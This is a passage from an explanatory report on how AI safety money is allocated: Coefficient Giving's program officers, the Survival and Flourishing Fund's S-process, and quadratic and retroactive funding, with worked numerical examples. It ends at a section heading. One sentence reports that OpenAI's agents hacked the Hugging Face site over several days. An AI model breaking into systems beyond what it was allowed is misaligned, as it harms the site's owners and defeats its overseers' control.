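# Program officers, the S-process, quadratic funding and retroactive rewards as ways to allocate AI safety money

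## What does it mean to choose a way of allocating AI safety money?

AI safety funding pays for work to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, such as capable systems acting against human interests or people using them to build weapons. Much of the money comes from a few very rich donors, who don't have the time or training to assess every proposal. They need a procedure that determines who examines a proposal, whose judgement counts, when the grant is paid and how large it is. The procedures in use range from review by salaried grantmakers to formulas that add up small donations, and a project that does well under one may get nothing under another.

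A theorist might ask a funder for two years' salary to look for a mathematical account of when an AI system will keep pursuing, after its release, the goals it appeared to have in training. Most such attempts fail. The value of a good one might not be clear for years, and only a handful of specialists could tell a promising draft from a hopeless one.

*Continued development of Commec* is a 2026 funding request from the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a small Swiss nonprofit. IBBIS asked for between $206,000 and $420,500 to keep developing Commec, a free program that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Companies that make DNA to order can use it to look for sequences of concern, find the regulated pathogens that an order most resembles and identify benign genes (Wheeler et al., 2024, *Developing a common global baseline for nucleic acid synthesis screening*).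 This is relevant to AI safety because a model might help somebody design a dangerous virus, and almost every way of making the virus from that design involves a DNA supplier. The smallest sum would cover one full-time developer, computing and overheads. IBBIS warned that without it, the project would drop into maintenance mode in November 2026.

The theorist's project is speculative safety research, meaning research on AI risk that will probably fail, whose value may be unclear for years and which few people can judge. Commec is a deployable defensive tool, meaning software, hardware or a service that protects people now or soon and whose use or performance an outsider can observe. IBBIS reports that Commec checks a sequence of 200 base pairs in under a second, raises false alarms on fewer than 2% of engineered sequences and catches more than 97% of proteins that an AI has redesigned to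 look unfamiliar. Since the code and databases are open, a sceptical funder could hire someone to repeat the test, which isn't possible with an unfinished theorem.

Even if a screening tool performs well, its benefit is uncertain. An attack that screening prevents leaves no trace, and IBBIS concedes that it cannot make companies install updates and that a free tool does not necessarily spread quickly.

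Many projects fall somewhere between the theorist and Commec. The Commec plan itself includes research with Microsoft and Fourth Eon Bio on how well its detection method can work against AI-designed proteins. Redwood Research, a laboratory that studies how AI systems might deceive their trainers, is closer to the theorist. But its chief scientist also helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face over several days, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That investigation had an immediate use, unlike the questions Redwood had spent years on.

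Some donors favour defensive tools on principle. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a policy called d/acc, for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration, in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His *d/acc* (2025) defines it as building technologies that shift the balance from offence toward defence without handing more power to central authorities. The essay covers physical, biological, cyber and information defence, so DNA screening clearly qualifies.

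### Why the market leaves both short of money

The theorem and the screening tool are both public goods. Other Internet's *Positive Sum Worlds* gives the usual economic definition of a public good: nobody can bar people from using it, and one person's use does not degrade anyone else's. Clean air is the standard example, and open-source code is a common modern one.

Markets supply too little of such things because each beneficiary does better by letting someone else pay. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 700 companies would each gain $600 a year from a well-maintained Commec. Together they would gain $420,000, which is more than the $343,500 that IBBIS needs for its full 2027 plan. But no company would pay $343,500 to gain $600, so each pays nothing and hopes that others will. A project is worth doing when its total benefit exceeds its cost, but a lone buyer will fund it only if the buyer's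 own benefit exceeds the cost. The gap is wider for screening because the people who gain most are those who never catch the disease, and they aren't customers of any DNA company.

IBBIS could sell licences, which would bring in revenue but also deter some of the companies whose orders most need checking. Wheeler et al. list the cost of developing screening tools among the barriers to adoption. The theorist has even less to sell, since a published proof is free to anyone who can follow it.

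Someone who does not expect the money back therefore has to pay, and the problem is how that person should choose what to fund. Buterin takes seriously the complaints that governments have used public goods funding to justify heavy-handed central planning, and that in practice it tends to reward whatever sounds good and insiders who know how to win favor. Both complaints are about how the choice is made, so a donor can accept them and still think the public good is worth paying for.

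### Paying before the work or after it

Startups also struggle for money early on, but investors fund them because a successful founder can later sell the company or its shares. In *Retroactive Public Goods Funding*, Buterin and the Optimism team identify this possible "exit" as the advantage startups have over ambitious projects with no business model. They propose paying for public goods once they have proved useful.

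A funder who decides beforehand must judge how promising the work is, and loses the money if it fails. A funder who decides afterwards can look at results, but someone else has to support the work until then. If the theorist needs $200,000 to live on and has a one-in-twenty chance of success, a prize for success would have to exceed $4 million for the attempt to pay off on average, and the theorist would still need $200,000 from savings or a backer. Commec is an easier case. Version 2.0, released in July 2026, screens a hundred times faster than its predecessor, so a funder could reward that improvement today. But the reward would help with next year's salaries only if it arrived before the developer left.

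### Letting someone else choose

Most donors delegate all or much of the decision to someone who knows more. The delegate may want something different from the donor, or come to over time. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who has helped the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose its grants four times, expects the next generation of AI donors to be very busy people with expertise in other fields. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a grantmaker, as saying that such people usually ask relatives or old friends to manage the giving, or set up a foundation, which often drifts from its founder's aims and seldom attracts the best evaluators.

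Donors who choose for themselves run into adverse selection. Applicants know their own prospects better than any funder does, so the proposals that reach an uninformed funder tend to be worse than average. Suppose 100 projects seek funding and 20 of them are good. Well-informed funders get there early and back 15 of the good ones. A newcomer who then invites applications gets 85, of which five are worth funding. Picking at random would now succeed about 6% of the time, down from 20% before the other funders chose. Habryka adds that applicants have a strong incentive to pitch aggressively, which makes evaluation adversarial.

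Delegating to professional regranters does not solve this problem. They also know about adverse selection, and Mowshowitz worries that their fear of it makes them bureaucratic and conservative, so that they all miss the same odd or small projects, which might well include the theorist's.

### Four designs, and how to compare them

Four designs address these problems in different ways. A program officer is a salaried grantmaker who finds, investigates and recommends grants in one field for a funder. Coefficient Giving, the largest AI safety funder, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, uses program officers. The S-process, short for "simulation process", uses an algorithm and a series of meetings to turn the separate judgements of several people, called recommenders, into grants. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons, both use it. Quadratic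 funding, which the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has run for years, adds money from a shared pool to small donations, so that a project with many donors receives far more than a project that raised the same total from one donor. Retroactive funding pays for finished work based on its judged or measured benefit, and its main test has come from Optimism, a network built on top of Ethereum.

The evidence on quadratic and retroactive funding comes mostly from outside AI safety. In *Three Fundamental Problems in Ethereum Public Goods Funding*, dwddao, sejalrekhan97 and colleagues say Ethereum's public goods programmes have distributed over $150 million in six years. They think three problems remain open even there: when money should flow, whose preferences should count, and how to measure outcomes and learn from them. For AI safety, it helps to break these problems down further.

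The choice depends partly on who holds the relevant knowledge. A few specialists may be able to tell whether the theorist's approach has a chance, but they would be outnumbered in a popular vote. Commec has many users, who find out whether it works by running it.

Allocation methods also differ in whether one enthusiastic person is enough to get a project funded. If so, unusual ideas can get funded, but so can that person's mistakes. Requiring broad agreement screens out both. This matters most when a funder expects most grants to fail and a few to succeed well enough to make up for the rest, an approach Coefficient Giving calls hits-based giving.

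Whether funders can pay for work after it is done depends largely on how soon anyone can see that it succeeded. That delay also affects who bears the cost of failure, which may be the donor, an investor or the person who did the work. A well-paid engineer can perhaps afford a year without reward, but a graduate student working on a theory usually can't.

People can also game every one of these methods, but in different ways. Applicants can befriend a program officer or flatter the judges of a retroactive round. Under quadratic funding, they can split one donor into fifty fake ones to collect more matching money, which is known as a Sybil attack. A donor has to ask which of these is easiest to spot and how much each costs to stop.

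The last consideration is the time a procedure takes. Mowshowitz reports that SFF's recommenders are supposed to spend 30 hours on a round, and that in 2026 they faced over 200 applications even after a preliminary filter, which leaves at most nine minutes for each. He has always spent longer, sometimes several times longer, and still felt short of time. On Lightcone Commons, funders pay for this work by adding 2% to a grant for the recommenders and 3% for the platform, with discounts for large donors (Habryka, *Lightcone Commons*, 2026). Applicants spend time too, and if two hundred teams have to write long proposals for thirty grants, nobody accounts for the hours they spend.

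### How much money there is

The 2025 tallies below are rough and based on public records and some guesswork. Manifund, the smallest of the three funders, is an open platform where projects post proposals publicly and individual regranters with their own budgets decide which to fund.

| Funder | AI safety giving, 2025 | Grants | Average grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | about $400 million | 226 | about $1.8 million |
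| SFF | about $35 million | 89 | about $390,000 |
| Manifund | about $6 million | 234 | about $26,000 |

These figures are estimates. The one for Coefficient Giving covers only grants it has made public, and the one for SFF includes a few million dollars for biosecurity and other causes. Some money may be counted twice because funders give through one another. Coefficient Giving's own figure for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, a slightly different category, rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025.

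The averages are also misleading, since a few huge grants raise them. Still, Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving with less than a sixtieth of the money. IBBIS's minimum of $206,000 is eight times Manifund's average grant and less than an eighth of Coefficient Giving's. A request that is large for one funder is therefore hardly worth a long investigation at another.

Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to the same AI work in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025.

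Share sales at AI companies may bring in a much larger sum. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the company's charitable commitments at about $144 billion at the 23 November share price. This figure covers a company fund holding 5% of the shares, the stock employees have pledged, and the company's match on those pledges. It excludes the seven co-founders' promise to give away 80% of their own equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Anthropic's prospectus describes that promise as voluntary and revocable.

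Little of this money is available yet. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (AsiaOne, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026), and the founders may have to wait until November. Donors can also leave shares indefinitely in a donor-advised fund, an account from which they recommend grants later. OpenAI has not gone public. Its finance chief told staff in August that it would do so in 2027 or sooner (Dina, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*, 2026), but a month later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not rush (Estrada, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, 2026).

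It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) mentions large donations to traditional nonprofits, direct payments to particular populations and help for workers displaced by AI. Employees' interests range from global health to animal welfare. Still, even a small share would change the field. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both companies go public. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports this projection with caution. One per cent of that amount would equal what Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025.

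Coefficient Giving is already making larger grants so that organisations have time to hire and plan before the new donors arrive. It says its main constraint is staff time.

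## How do program officers at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, choose grants?

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna launched Coefficient Giving in 2011. Most of the $7 billion it has given away came from their fortune, according to Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (2026). Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that the couple built Coefficient Giving instead of hiring staff for their own foundation, Good Ventures, and always intended other donors to use Coefficient Giving's research too.

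### How a project reaches an officer

Program officers find most grantees themselves. In *Our Grantmaking So Far*, Toner describes how they did this in the organisation's early years. Often someone in the field told an officer about a group that needed money. At other times the officer had a project in mind and looked for people to do it. Officers would back an especially able person whose idea seemed only reasonable, and they also tried to identify kinds of organisation that a field conspicuously lacked.

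These habits favour people whom the officer already knows or hears about. A theorist with no contacts needs an open call, and Open Philanthropy ran one in early 2025. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) invited technical AI safety researchers to apply for a total of roughly $40 million over five months, with more available if enough good proposals arrived. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, which staff aimed to answer within two weeks. Those with promising ideas then sent a research plan, a timeline and a budget. For a small grant, this and a short video call would probably be enough. Staff hoped to decide within about two months of receiving a full proposal, so an applicant who took the recommended six weeks to write one could expect a decision about four months after sending the expression of interest. Grants would typically be $50,000 to $5 million, and overheads could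 add no more than 10%.

The call listed 21 research areas. Staff marked eight as favourites, mostly experiments on existing models, such as finding inputs that make a model misbehave or testing whether safeguards would hold against a model trying to subvert them. They set a high bar for three others: model designs that are easier to understand, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligent systems. The theorist who wants two years' salary could apply under the theoretical study of why models generalise as they do, which was in neither group.

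Open Philanthropy admitted that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew, and that it wasn't a ranking of importance. Favouring familiar areas is a sensible way to avoid backing work that nobody on the staff can judge, but it also means that the officers' own training limits what outsiders can get funded.

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger says the call helped the technical team give away $157 million in 2025, up from $46 million in 2024, through more than 200 grants. He doesn't give a separate total for the call, so these figures don't show whether it paid out more or less than the planned $40 million.

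The biosecurity team used a similar short form for *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* (2026), which asked for no more than 500 words. A DNA-screening tool such as Commec fits the call's aim of stopping engineered biological threats before they emerge.

### From first conversation to payment

Outside these calls, an officer who finds a project promising talks to the people behind it and writes a short note for a manager or other senior colleague. Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* explains that this early check saves applicants from preparing detailed material for a grant that is unlikely to be approved. Some teams use it only for large or complex grants.

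A typical investigation then takes one to three months and about 20 hours of the applicant's time. The officer asks what the work would achieve, what might go wrong, and what the applicant would do with more or less money. For the last question, an officer wants an answer like IBBIS's range of budgets for Commec. The officer may also consider whether someone else would pay for the work. Toner says Open Philanthropy sometimes offered only part of the sum, hoping other funders would contribute too.

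The officer writes up the case, including any doubts, and sends it to the people who must approve it. They usually decide within two weeks. In 2016 every grant needed the approval of both Tuna and Holden Karnofsky, who then led the organisation. Coefficient Giving says a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the officer. Staff recently approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation with him. Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, is setting up an institute to draw top mathematicians into AI safety. That institute might suit the theorist better than the 2025 call did.

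Coefficient Giving generally recommends a grant to its own grantmaking arm, to Good Ventures or to another partner, which carries out legal checks, makes the formal decision and pays the grant. More than 99.5% of the grants that staff approve are paid, and in most of the other cases the applicant asked to cancel or postpone. Because the formal decision rarely changes the outcome, the donors' influence must come mostly from setting budgets and choosing causes. In 2024 the median wait for payment was 22 days for individuals and 76 days for universities outside the United States.

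After that, the officer usually checks in about every six months. Most grantees don't have to write formal reports. Near the end of the grant, the officer investigates again, focusing more on what the money has achieved, and decides whether to recommend a renewal. Officers recently recommended giving Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, $68 million over three years, more than double its support over the previous four.

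### Why so few people decide

In its 2016 case for hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy rejected the idea that a large committee is safer than one officer and one approver.

The argument starts from expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability. A $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 early deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000, since 0.1 × 5,000 = 500. A funder who cares only about expected value should therefore accept a 90% chance of failure whenever success would do more than ten times as much good as the safe alternative.

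Open Philanthropy thought the history of philanthropy supported making such bets, citing the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of the crop research behind the Green Revolution and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill. These cases show that such bets can succeed enormously, but it's hard to say whether the strategy as a whole works without knowing how many similar bets failed.

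Open Philanthropy explicitly designed its process to put major weight on the views of individual leaders and program officers, according to Karnofsky (2016) in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. It expected compromise among many decision-makers to produce defensible grants but few extraordinary ones. It also decided against requiring strong evidence, deferring to expert opinion, or rejecting a grant because the reasons for it were hard to put in writing.

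By March 2017 Open Philanthropy had a 50/40/10 rule, described by Toner, for how far senior staff had to agree with a program officer's grants. They had to understand and support at least 50% of the officer's grantmaking. For up to another 40%, it was enough that they could easily imagine agreeing if they knew more. The officer could use the remaining 10% for grants that met neither test, subject to basic checks for risks to the organisation. An officer who gave away $10 million a year could therefore give $1 million of it to theorists whom no senior staff member found convincing. Some senior program staff still have a small pool for discretionary grants.

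Berger's main example of an early AI grant that succeeded is MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It received $250,000 in 2019, when it was a student side project, and its first cohort had five fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. But MATS admits only 4–7% of applicants, and people that able and motivated might often have entered the field anyway, so the 80% figure probably overstates the programme's effect.

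Berger also discloses that his wife works at MATS. Ties like this are common in a small field. In 2016 Open Philanthropy accepted that officers would often be friends with the people they funded, because excluding friends might mean missing some of the best ideas. Under Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy*, officers must list relatives, partners, close friends, former employers and mentors whose interests might overlap with their grants, and update the list at least once a year. The legal team can recommend an independent reviewer or remove the officer from the case. This should reduce favouritism, but it won't help much if an officer and their friends all share a mistaken idea.

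### How well officers predict results

Officers can attach predictions to their write-ups, such as a 70% chance that a grantee will reach some milestone within a year. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, analysed predictions from the whole organisation, not just its AI work. Staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of the 1,345 that were ready to score, they had marked 743 as true or false.

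Prieto measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25, and Open Philanthropy's staff did only modestly better, at 0.217.

Events mostly happened about as often as staff expected. The exception was forecasts above 90%, which came true only slightly more than half the time. But there were just eight of these, too few to establish much.

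Staff's bigger weakness was distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Resolution, the standard measure of this skill, runs from 0 to 0.25 when half of all events happen, and staff reached 0.037. Errors in calibration added only about 0.004 to the final score, which would otherwise have been 0.213 (0.25 minus 0.037). Prieto notes that staff made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and more effort might have improved them.

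The 0.217 score measures the accuracy of predictions, not the quality of the grants. Many of the scored predictions concerned matters such as hiring staff or renewing the grant, which can go well even if the project does no good. Only 13% looked four or more years ahead, and the theorist's work might take longer than that to prove useful. The scored predictions also weren't a random sample, and the person who made a prediction usually scored it. An officer who wants a grant approved also has a reason to sound confident.

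### Starting projects that nobody has proposed

Program officers who wait for applications can fund only the work people propose. Coefficient Giving says AI safety has gaps because it and other funders receive no promising applications for most of the activities that would help.

Several of the missing projects it lists are deployable defensive tools. One is software that would let companies develop and run advanced models inside protected hardware, which keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. Another is router software to spot and block theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The list also includes tools to monitor everyday use for dangerous AI behaviour, better systems for reporting incidents, and policy work in neglected countries.

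In active grantmaking, staff start with a gap and sketch an organisation that could fill it. They then look for a founder, try to persuade that person to take the money, and reshape the plan around the founder's strengths and views. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, is a public call for such founders. Junior fellows on the technical team may also assess possible projects, interview experts and pitch neglected work to potential grantees, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*.

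Berger says that many of the organisation's best grants began with staff recruiting a founder when there was nothing yet to fund. The eventual grants were far above the minimum standard, but this approach takes much more work per dollar at first. Berger also warns against funders thinking they have all the answers and treating grantees almost like subcontractors.

An officer who thought of a project, recruited its founder and argued for its first grant may also find it hard to admit that the idea was bad when the grant comes up for renewal. The published conflict policy deals mainly with personal and financial ties, not this kind of attachment.

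### Too much money for too few people

In late 2025 the technical AI safety team had three grantmakers and was advertising for more. Coefficient Giving's job advertisement, *Senior Program Associate/Associate Program Officer/Senior Program Officer, Technical AI Safety* (2025), lists the team's giving as $40 million in 2024 and more than $130 million in 2025, slightly below the totals Berger later published. If three people handled all 200-odd grants in 2025, each completed more than one a week. With investigations averaging two months, each would have had about eleven open at any time, not counting the proposals they turned down.

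According to the advertisement, the team had to triage promising proposals aggressively instead of investigating them. The theorist could therefore go without funding even though no one had decided that the idea was bad.

By mid-2026 about 70 people worked on AI safety across Coefficient Giving's teams, by a rough outside count, but staff still see a shortage of grantmakers. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* argues that philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI safety and governance within several years, and that most of this money is waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects and find founders. A recruitment post can be expected to stress the shortage, but the team's workload in 2025 makes the claim believable. Hiring is difficult partly because some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at AI companies,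 while the top of the advertised salary range for a senior program officer was about $287,000.

Larger grants ease the problem because a single investigation can then direct far more money. Most of Coefficient Giving's grants of over $20 million to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026. The largest in AI safety is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving to expand rigorous alignment research. That is more than the technical team's total giving in 2025. Redwood Research received $36 million in November 2025, and officers have since recommended more than $70 million over two years.

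The $160 million would also pay 800 theorists $200,000 each, but someone would have to select them. A funder short of staff will naturally prefer the one large grant, even if some of the individuals would have been better value.

### When officers make the same mistake

Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the money in AI safety that its errors affect the whole field. Berger acknowledges that the technical team started slowly before growing in 2025, and that few other funders were large enough to fill the gap in the meantime. He also says that for several years he half expected AI progress to slow down, and that people who predicted faster progress were more accurate.

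To spread its risk, Coefficient Giving supports work that should be useful in many possible futures, and it has added a team to plan for transformative AI arriving within the next few years. This protects well against a wrong forecast about timing, but less well against a prejudice that the officers share, because the organisation expects to rely heavily on its grantmakers' own views, often about entire research agendas. For example, if the few people who assess technical work all underrate theory, having separate teams for governance and biosecurity won't help theorists get funded.

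Oliver Habryka, whose Lightcone Commons seeks some of the same donors, objects to full-time grantmaking itself. He argued to Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, that grantmaking suffers as a full-time profession because grantmakers stop experiencing the work they judge. He thinks Coefficient Giving stayed on track because many of its staff also did research and published their ideas, which they no longer do.

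The departures that Berger reports give Habryka's picture some support. Tom Davidson, Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who all worked on broad questions of AI strategy, left in 2025, and Berger says that rebuilding an AI research team may be a priority. But Habryka's picture fits the technical team less well, since its officers Jake Mendel and Max Nadeau both did technical research before becoming grantmakers, as MATS notes.

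### Depending on one couple's money

Having one main donor makes quick and unusual grants easier, because officers don't have to satisfy many donors. But they can't fund work that Moskovitz and Tuna won't pay for, unless another donor will. *Grantmaking Process* doesn't list the subjects that Good Ventures excludes, so a rejected applicant can't tell from it whether the obstacle was the officer or the donor.

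Grants also depend on the size of Moskovitz's fortune. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, who funds SFF, both have a lot of their wealth riding on AI. If the value of AI companies fell by 80%, the biggest AI safety funders might all have to cut back at once. One person Chen consulted suggested that this may be fine because money would be worth much less in such a world, presumably because dangerous AI would be further off. That might be true for the field as a whole, but a research group could still lose its funding halfway through a project.

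Habryka also complains that Coefficient Giving now puts a lot of weight on protecting its funders' reputation and rarely publishes write-ups that outsiders can check. Published reasoning has indeed declined. Open Philanthropy once wrote about every grant in detail, but by March 2017 it instead added basic information on almost all grants to a database and wrote fuller accounts mainly for large, controversial or especially interesting ones. The communications team drafts these pages and the program officer reviews them, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*.

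Hits-based giving offers a defence of this reticence. Officers who expect to defend every grant in public may avoid the ones that are hard to explain, which could include the best. But outsiders then can't tell a bold grant from a careless one, or whether staff rejected a grant on its merits or to spare the donor embarrassment.

Berger replies that seeming weird is bad for an organisation's reputation, but that philanthropy should often accept this. He told Smith that philanthropy has a natural role in supporting causes that have a strong ethical argument but no majority or market behind them. AI safety looked much stranger ten years ago, which is some evidence that the organisation has been willing to seem weird.

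Another risk is that staff settle their differences privately and show the donor a united front. The officer and the approvers discuss the write-up among themselves before a recommendation goes out for formal approval, which it almost always gets. A donor who sees only the recommendation won't know if several other officers thought the grant was a waste of money. Habryka expects Anthropic employees who start giving to discover that there were many grants their advisers never showed them for fear of seeming weird, although he was talking mainly about advisers such as Longview Philanthropy.

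Coefficient Giving mentions in its call for AI governance proposals that its staff disagree on many points. Its internal write-ups also include the program officer's reservations, which would help a donor who read them. Tuna took part in the discussion when she had to approve every grant. A typical grant now needs approval from only one colleague, so the donor can be much less involved.

### What more donors would change

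Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, of which over $200 million came from donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors had provided less than half as much the year before. Berger says the new name reflects this shift towards funds with several donors. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that the organisation now offers free advice to anyone who wants to give away a significant amount, and the team that works with donors grew from two people to ten.

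Having more donors should give officers more freedom in some cases. If Good Ventures declines a project, officers can look for another backer, and a fall in Moskovitz's wealth would do less damage. But Berger also expects more donors to bring more caution, some of which he thinks will be appropriate. He hopes to limit it by giving junior staff more autonomy and shortening the approval process for lower-risk grants.

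The new money will probably come from employees of AI companies, who hold shares that would lose value in the same crash that hurt the existing funders. These employees may also fund groups that investigate their employers. Berger told Smith that one wouldn't necessarily want the companies regulating themselves, and that Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Nobody can tell yet whether officers will feel free to fund harsh critics of Anthropic once its employees are major donors.

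More donors also don't mean more independent judgement, because ten donors who give through the same fund still rely on the same few officers. The theorist still has to convince one of those officers.

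## How does the S-process turn separate judgements into grants?

Under the S-process, several recommenders would assess the theorist at once. The theorist would need to convince only one of them, because each recommender directs a share of the money and can spend it without the others' agreement.

The staff of the Survival and Flourishing Fund draw up a list of possible recommenders with the funder, who since 2024 has been Jaan Tallinn alone. In 2021 Tallinn made the final selection partly at random. The panel changes from round to round, so an applicant who reapplies will probably have different judges. An application is guaranteed a place only if it has already won a speculation grant, a quick grant that one trusted person makes from a personal budget. Recommenders can add applications without one, but rarely do. They must at least skim every application that has a guaranteed place.

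### Turning opinions into curves

Recommenders don't vote yes or no. For each project they draw a marginal value function, a curve giving the value of the next dollar to the project, given how much it has already received. In 2021 the software built this curve from three settings: the value of the first dollar, the point beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the line between them bends. If the line is straight, the value of the next dollar after a project has received x dollars is

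v(x) = F × (1 − x/L),

where F is the value of the first dollar and L is the last useful dollar. A recommender who gives the theorist F = 10 and L = $200,000 thinks the first dollar is worth 10, the dollar after $100,000 is worth 5, and the dollar after $200,000 is worth nothing.

A curve is more useful than a single figure because nobody knows beforehand what the other recommenders will give. If someone else has given the theorist $150,000, the curve shows how much this recommender still wants to add.

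Some projects don't fit a curve on which each extra dollar is worth less than the one before. The smallest budget for Commec, the DNA-screening program, pays for one full-time developer, and half a developer's salary might achieve much less than half as much. The second $100,000 would then be worth more than the first, but the 2021 settings only allowed the value to decline. A curve that stays high and drops late is more accurate, but still not correct.

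The funder draws the same kind of curve for each recommender, showing how much the funder values letting that person direct another dollar, given how much they already direct. Suppose a funder has $300,000. Alice's curve starts at 10 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $400,000, while Bob's starts at 6 and falls in a straight line to 0 at $600,000. Alice directs the first $160,000, which brings her curve down to 6, where Bob's starts. The remaining $140,000 is split so that the two curves stay equal, and Alice ends up directing $200,000 and Bob $100,000, with both curves at 5. In the 2021 round, the recommender who directed the most money had about twice as much as the one who directed the least.

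### Taking turns

Once the curves are in place, the software simulates the spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes an algorithm in which recommenders take turns, each giving to whichever project they value funding most at that point. In 2021 each turn was worth $1,000. Every gift moves the project along every recommender's curve for it, so the next recommender's choice treats the project as already having the money. No real money moves at this stage, and the organisers can rerun the simulation whenever somebody changes a number.

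Suppose the funder trusts Alice, Bob and Carol equally and gives each $100,000 to allocate. Alice values the first dollar given to project S at 10, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to 0 at $200,000. Bob and Carol value S at 0. All three value the first dollar given to project M at 5, with the value falling in a straight line to 0 at $900,000.

Bob and Carol put everything into M. Alice compares the two projects at every turn:

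| Each recommender has given | S has | Next dollar to S, for Alice | M has | Next dollar to M, for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | 10 | $0 | 5 |
| $50,000 | $50,000 | 7.5 | $100,000 | 4.44 |
| $100,000 | $100,000 | 5 | $200,000 | 3.89 |

S is ahead for Alice at every step, so she gives it all her money. S ends with $100,000 and M with $200,000.

A committee that averaged the three curves and spent the $300,000 as one pot would instead give it all to M and nothing to S. The average value of the first dollar to S is (10 + 0 + 0)/3 = 3.33. The average for M starts at 5 and falls to 5 × (1 − 300,000/900,000) = 3.33 only once M has received the whole pot, so M stays ahead of S until the last dollar.

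One enthusiastic recommender is thus enough to get a project funded, and SFF intends this. SFF says in its announcements that the system generally favours projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that everyone is excited to fund. The algorithm also does not account for objections, so Bob's zero has the same effect whether he thinks S is a waste of money or dangerous.

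Taking turns also removes one reason to exaggerate. The algorithm compares Alice's figures only with each other, not with Bob's, so multiplying all of them by a hundred would change nothing. Under averaging, she could get S about $174,000 of the $300,000 by raising its figure from 10 to 100 and leaving M's alone.

A champion's power is limited by the budget the funder allows and by the champion's own curve. If Alice had $150,000 and the others $75,000 each, she would stop funding S at $120,000, where S and M are both worth 4 to her, and give her remaining $30,000 to M.

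In 2021, recommenders could also leave money with the funder for later rounds by allocating it to "hold", an imaginary organisation on the list of applicants. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol each valued every saved dollar at 4. The value of another dollar to M would fall to 4 at $180,000, so Bob and Carol would hold back $10,000 each. S would still get its $100,000, because Alice values even the last of those dollars at 5. "Hold" therefore lets each recommender set their own minimum standard.

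### Meetings, conflicts and the funder's last word

Between simulations, the recommenders discuss topics chosen by approval voting. Each recommender ticks every topic they want to discuss, and the topics with the most ticks come first. The 2021 software also highlighted the largest disagreements.

Bob can't block Alice's grant to S, so he can reduce it only by changing her mind in these discussions. If he persuaded her that the first dollar to S was worth 6 instead of 10, she would fund S only up to $75,000 and give her other $25,000 to M.

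The group deals with conflicts of interest before it discusses applicants. In 2021, recommenders looked through the applications, declared their ties, and voted at the first meeting on which ties mattered. A recommender with a conflict could answer questions about the applicant but couldn't join the discussion or fund the project. The project can still get money if another recommender likes it, but it gets nothing if its only supporter has a conflict. That could easily happen to the theorist, since the few people able to judge the work may have collaborated on it.

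Recommenders can change their curves until the end of the last meeting, when the software locks them. The funder may then adjust the amounts and isn't bound by the results. In 2023 the recommended grant for Max Tegmark's research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was $223,000, but Tallinn had already decided on his own to give it $1 million.

Recommenders can publicly object to a grant that someone else chose. The published list marks such a grant with one asterisk, or with two if two or more people objected. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) puts two asterisks beside the company Ovelle Bio, which was still recommended for $667,000.

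### Tracks and the average recommender

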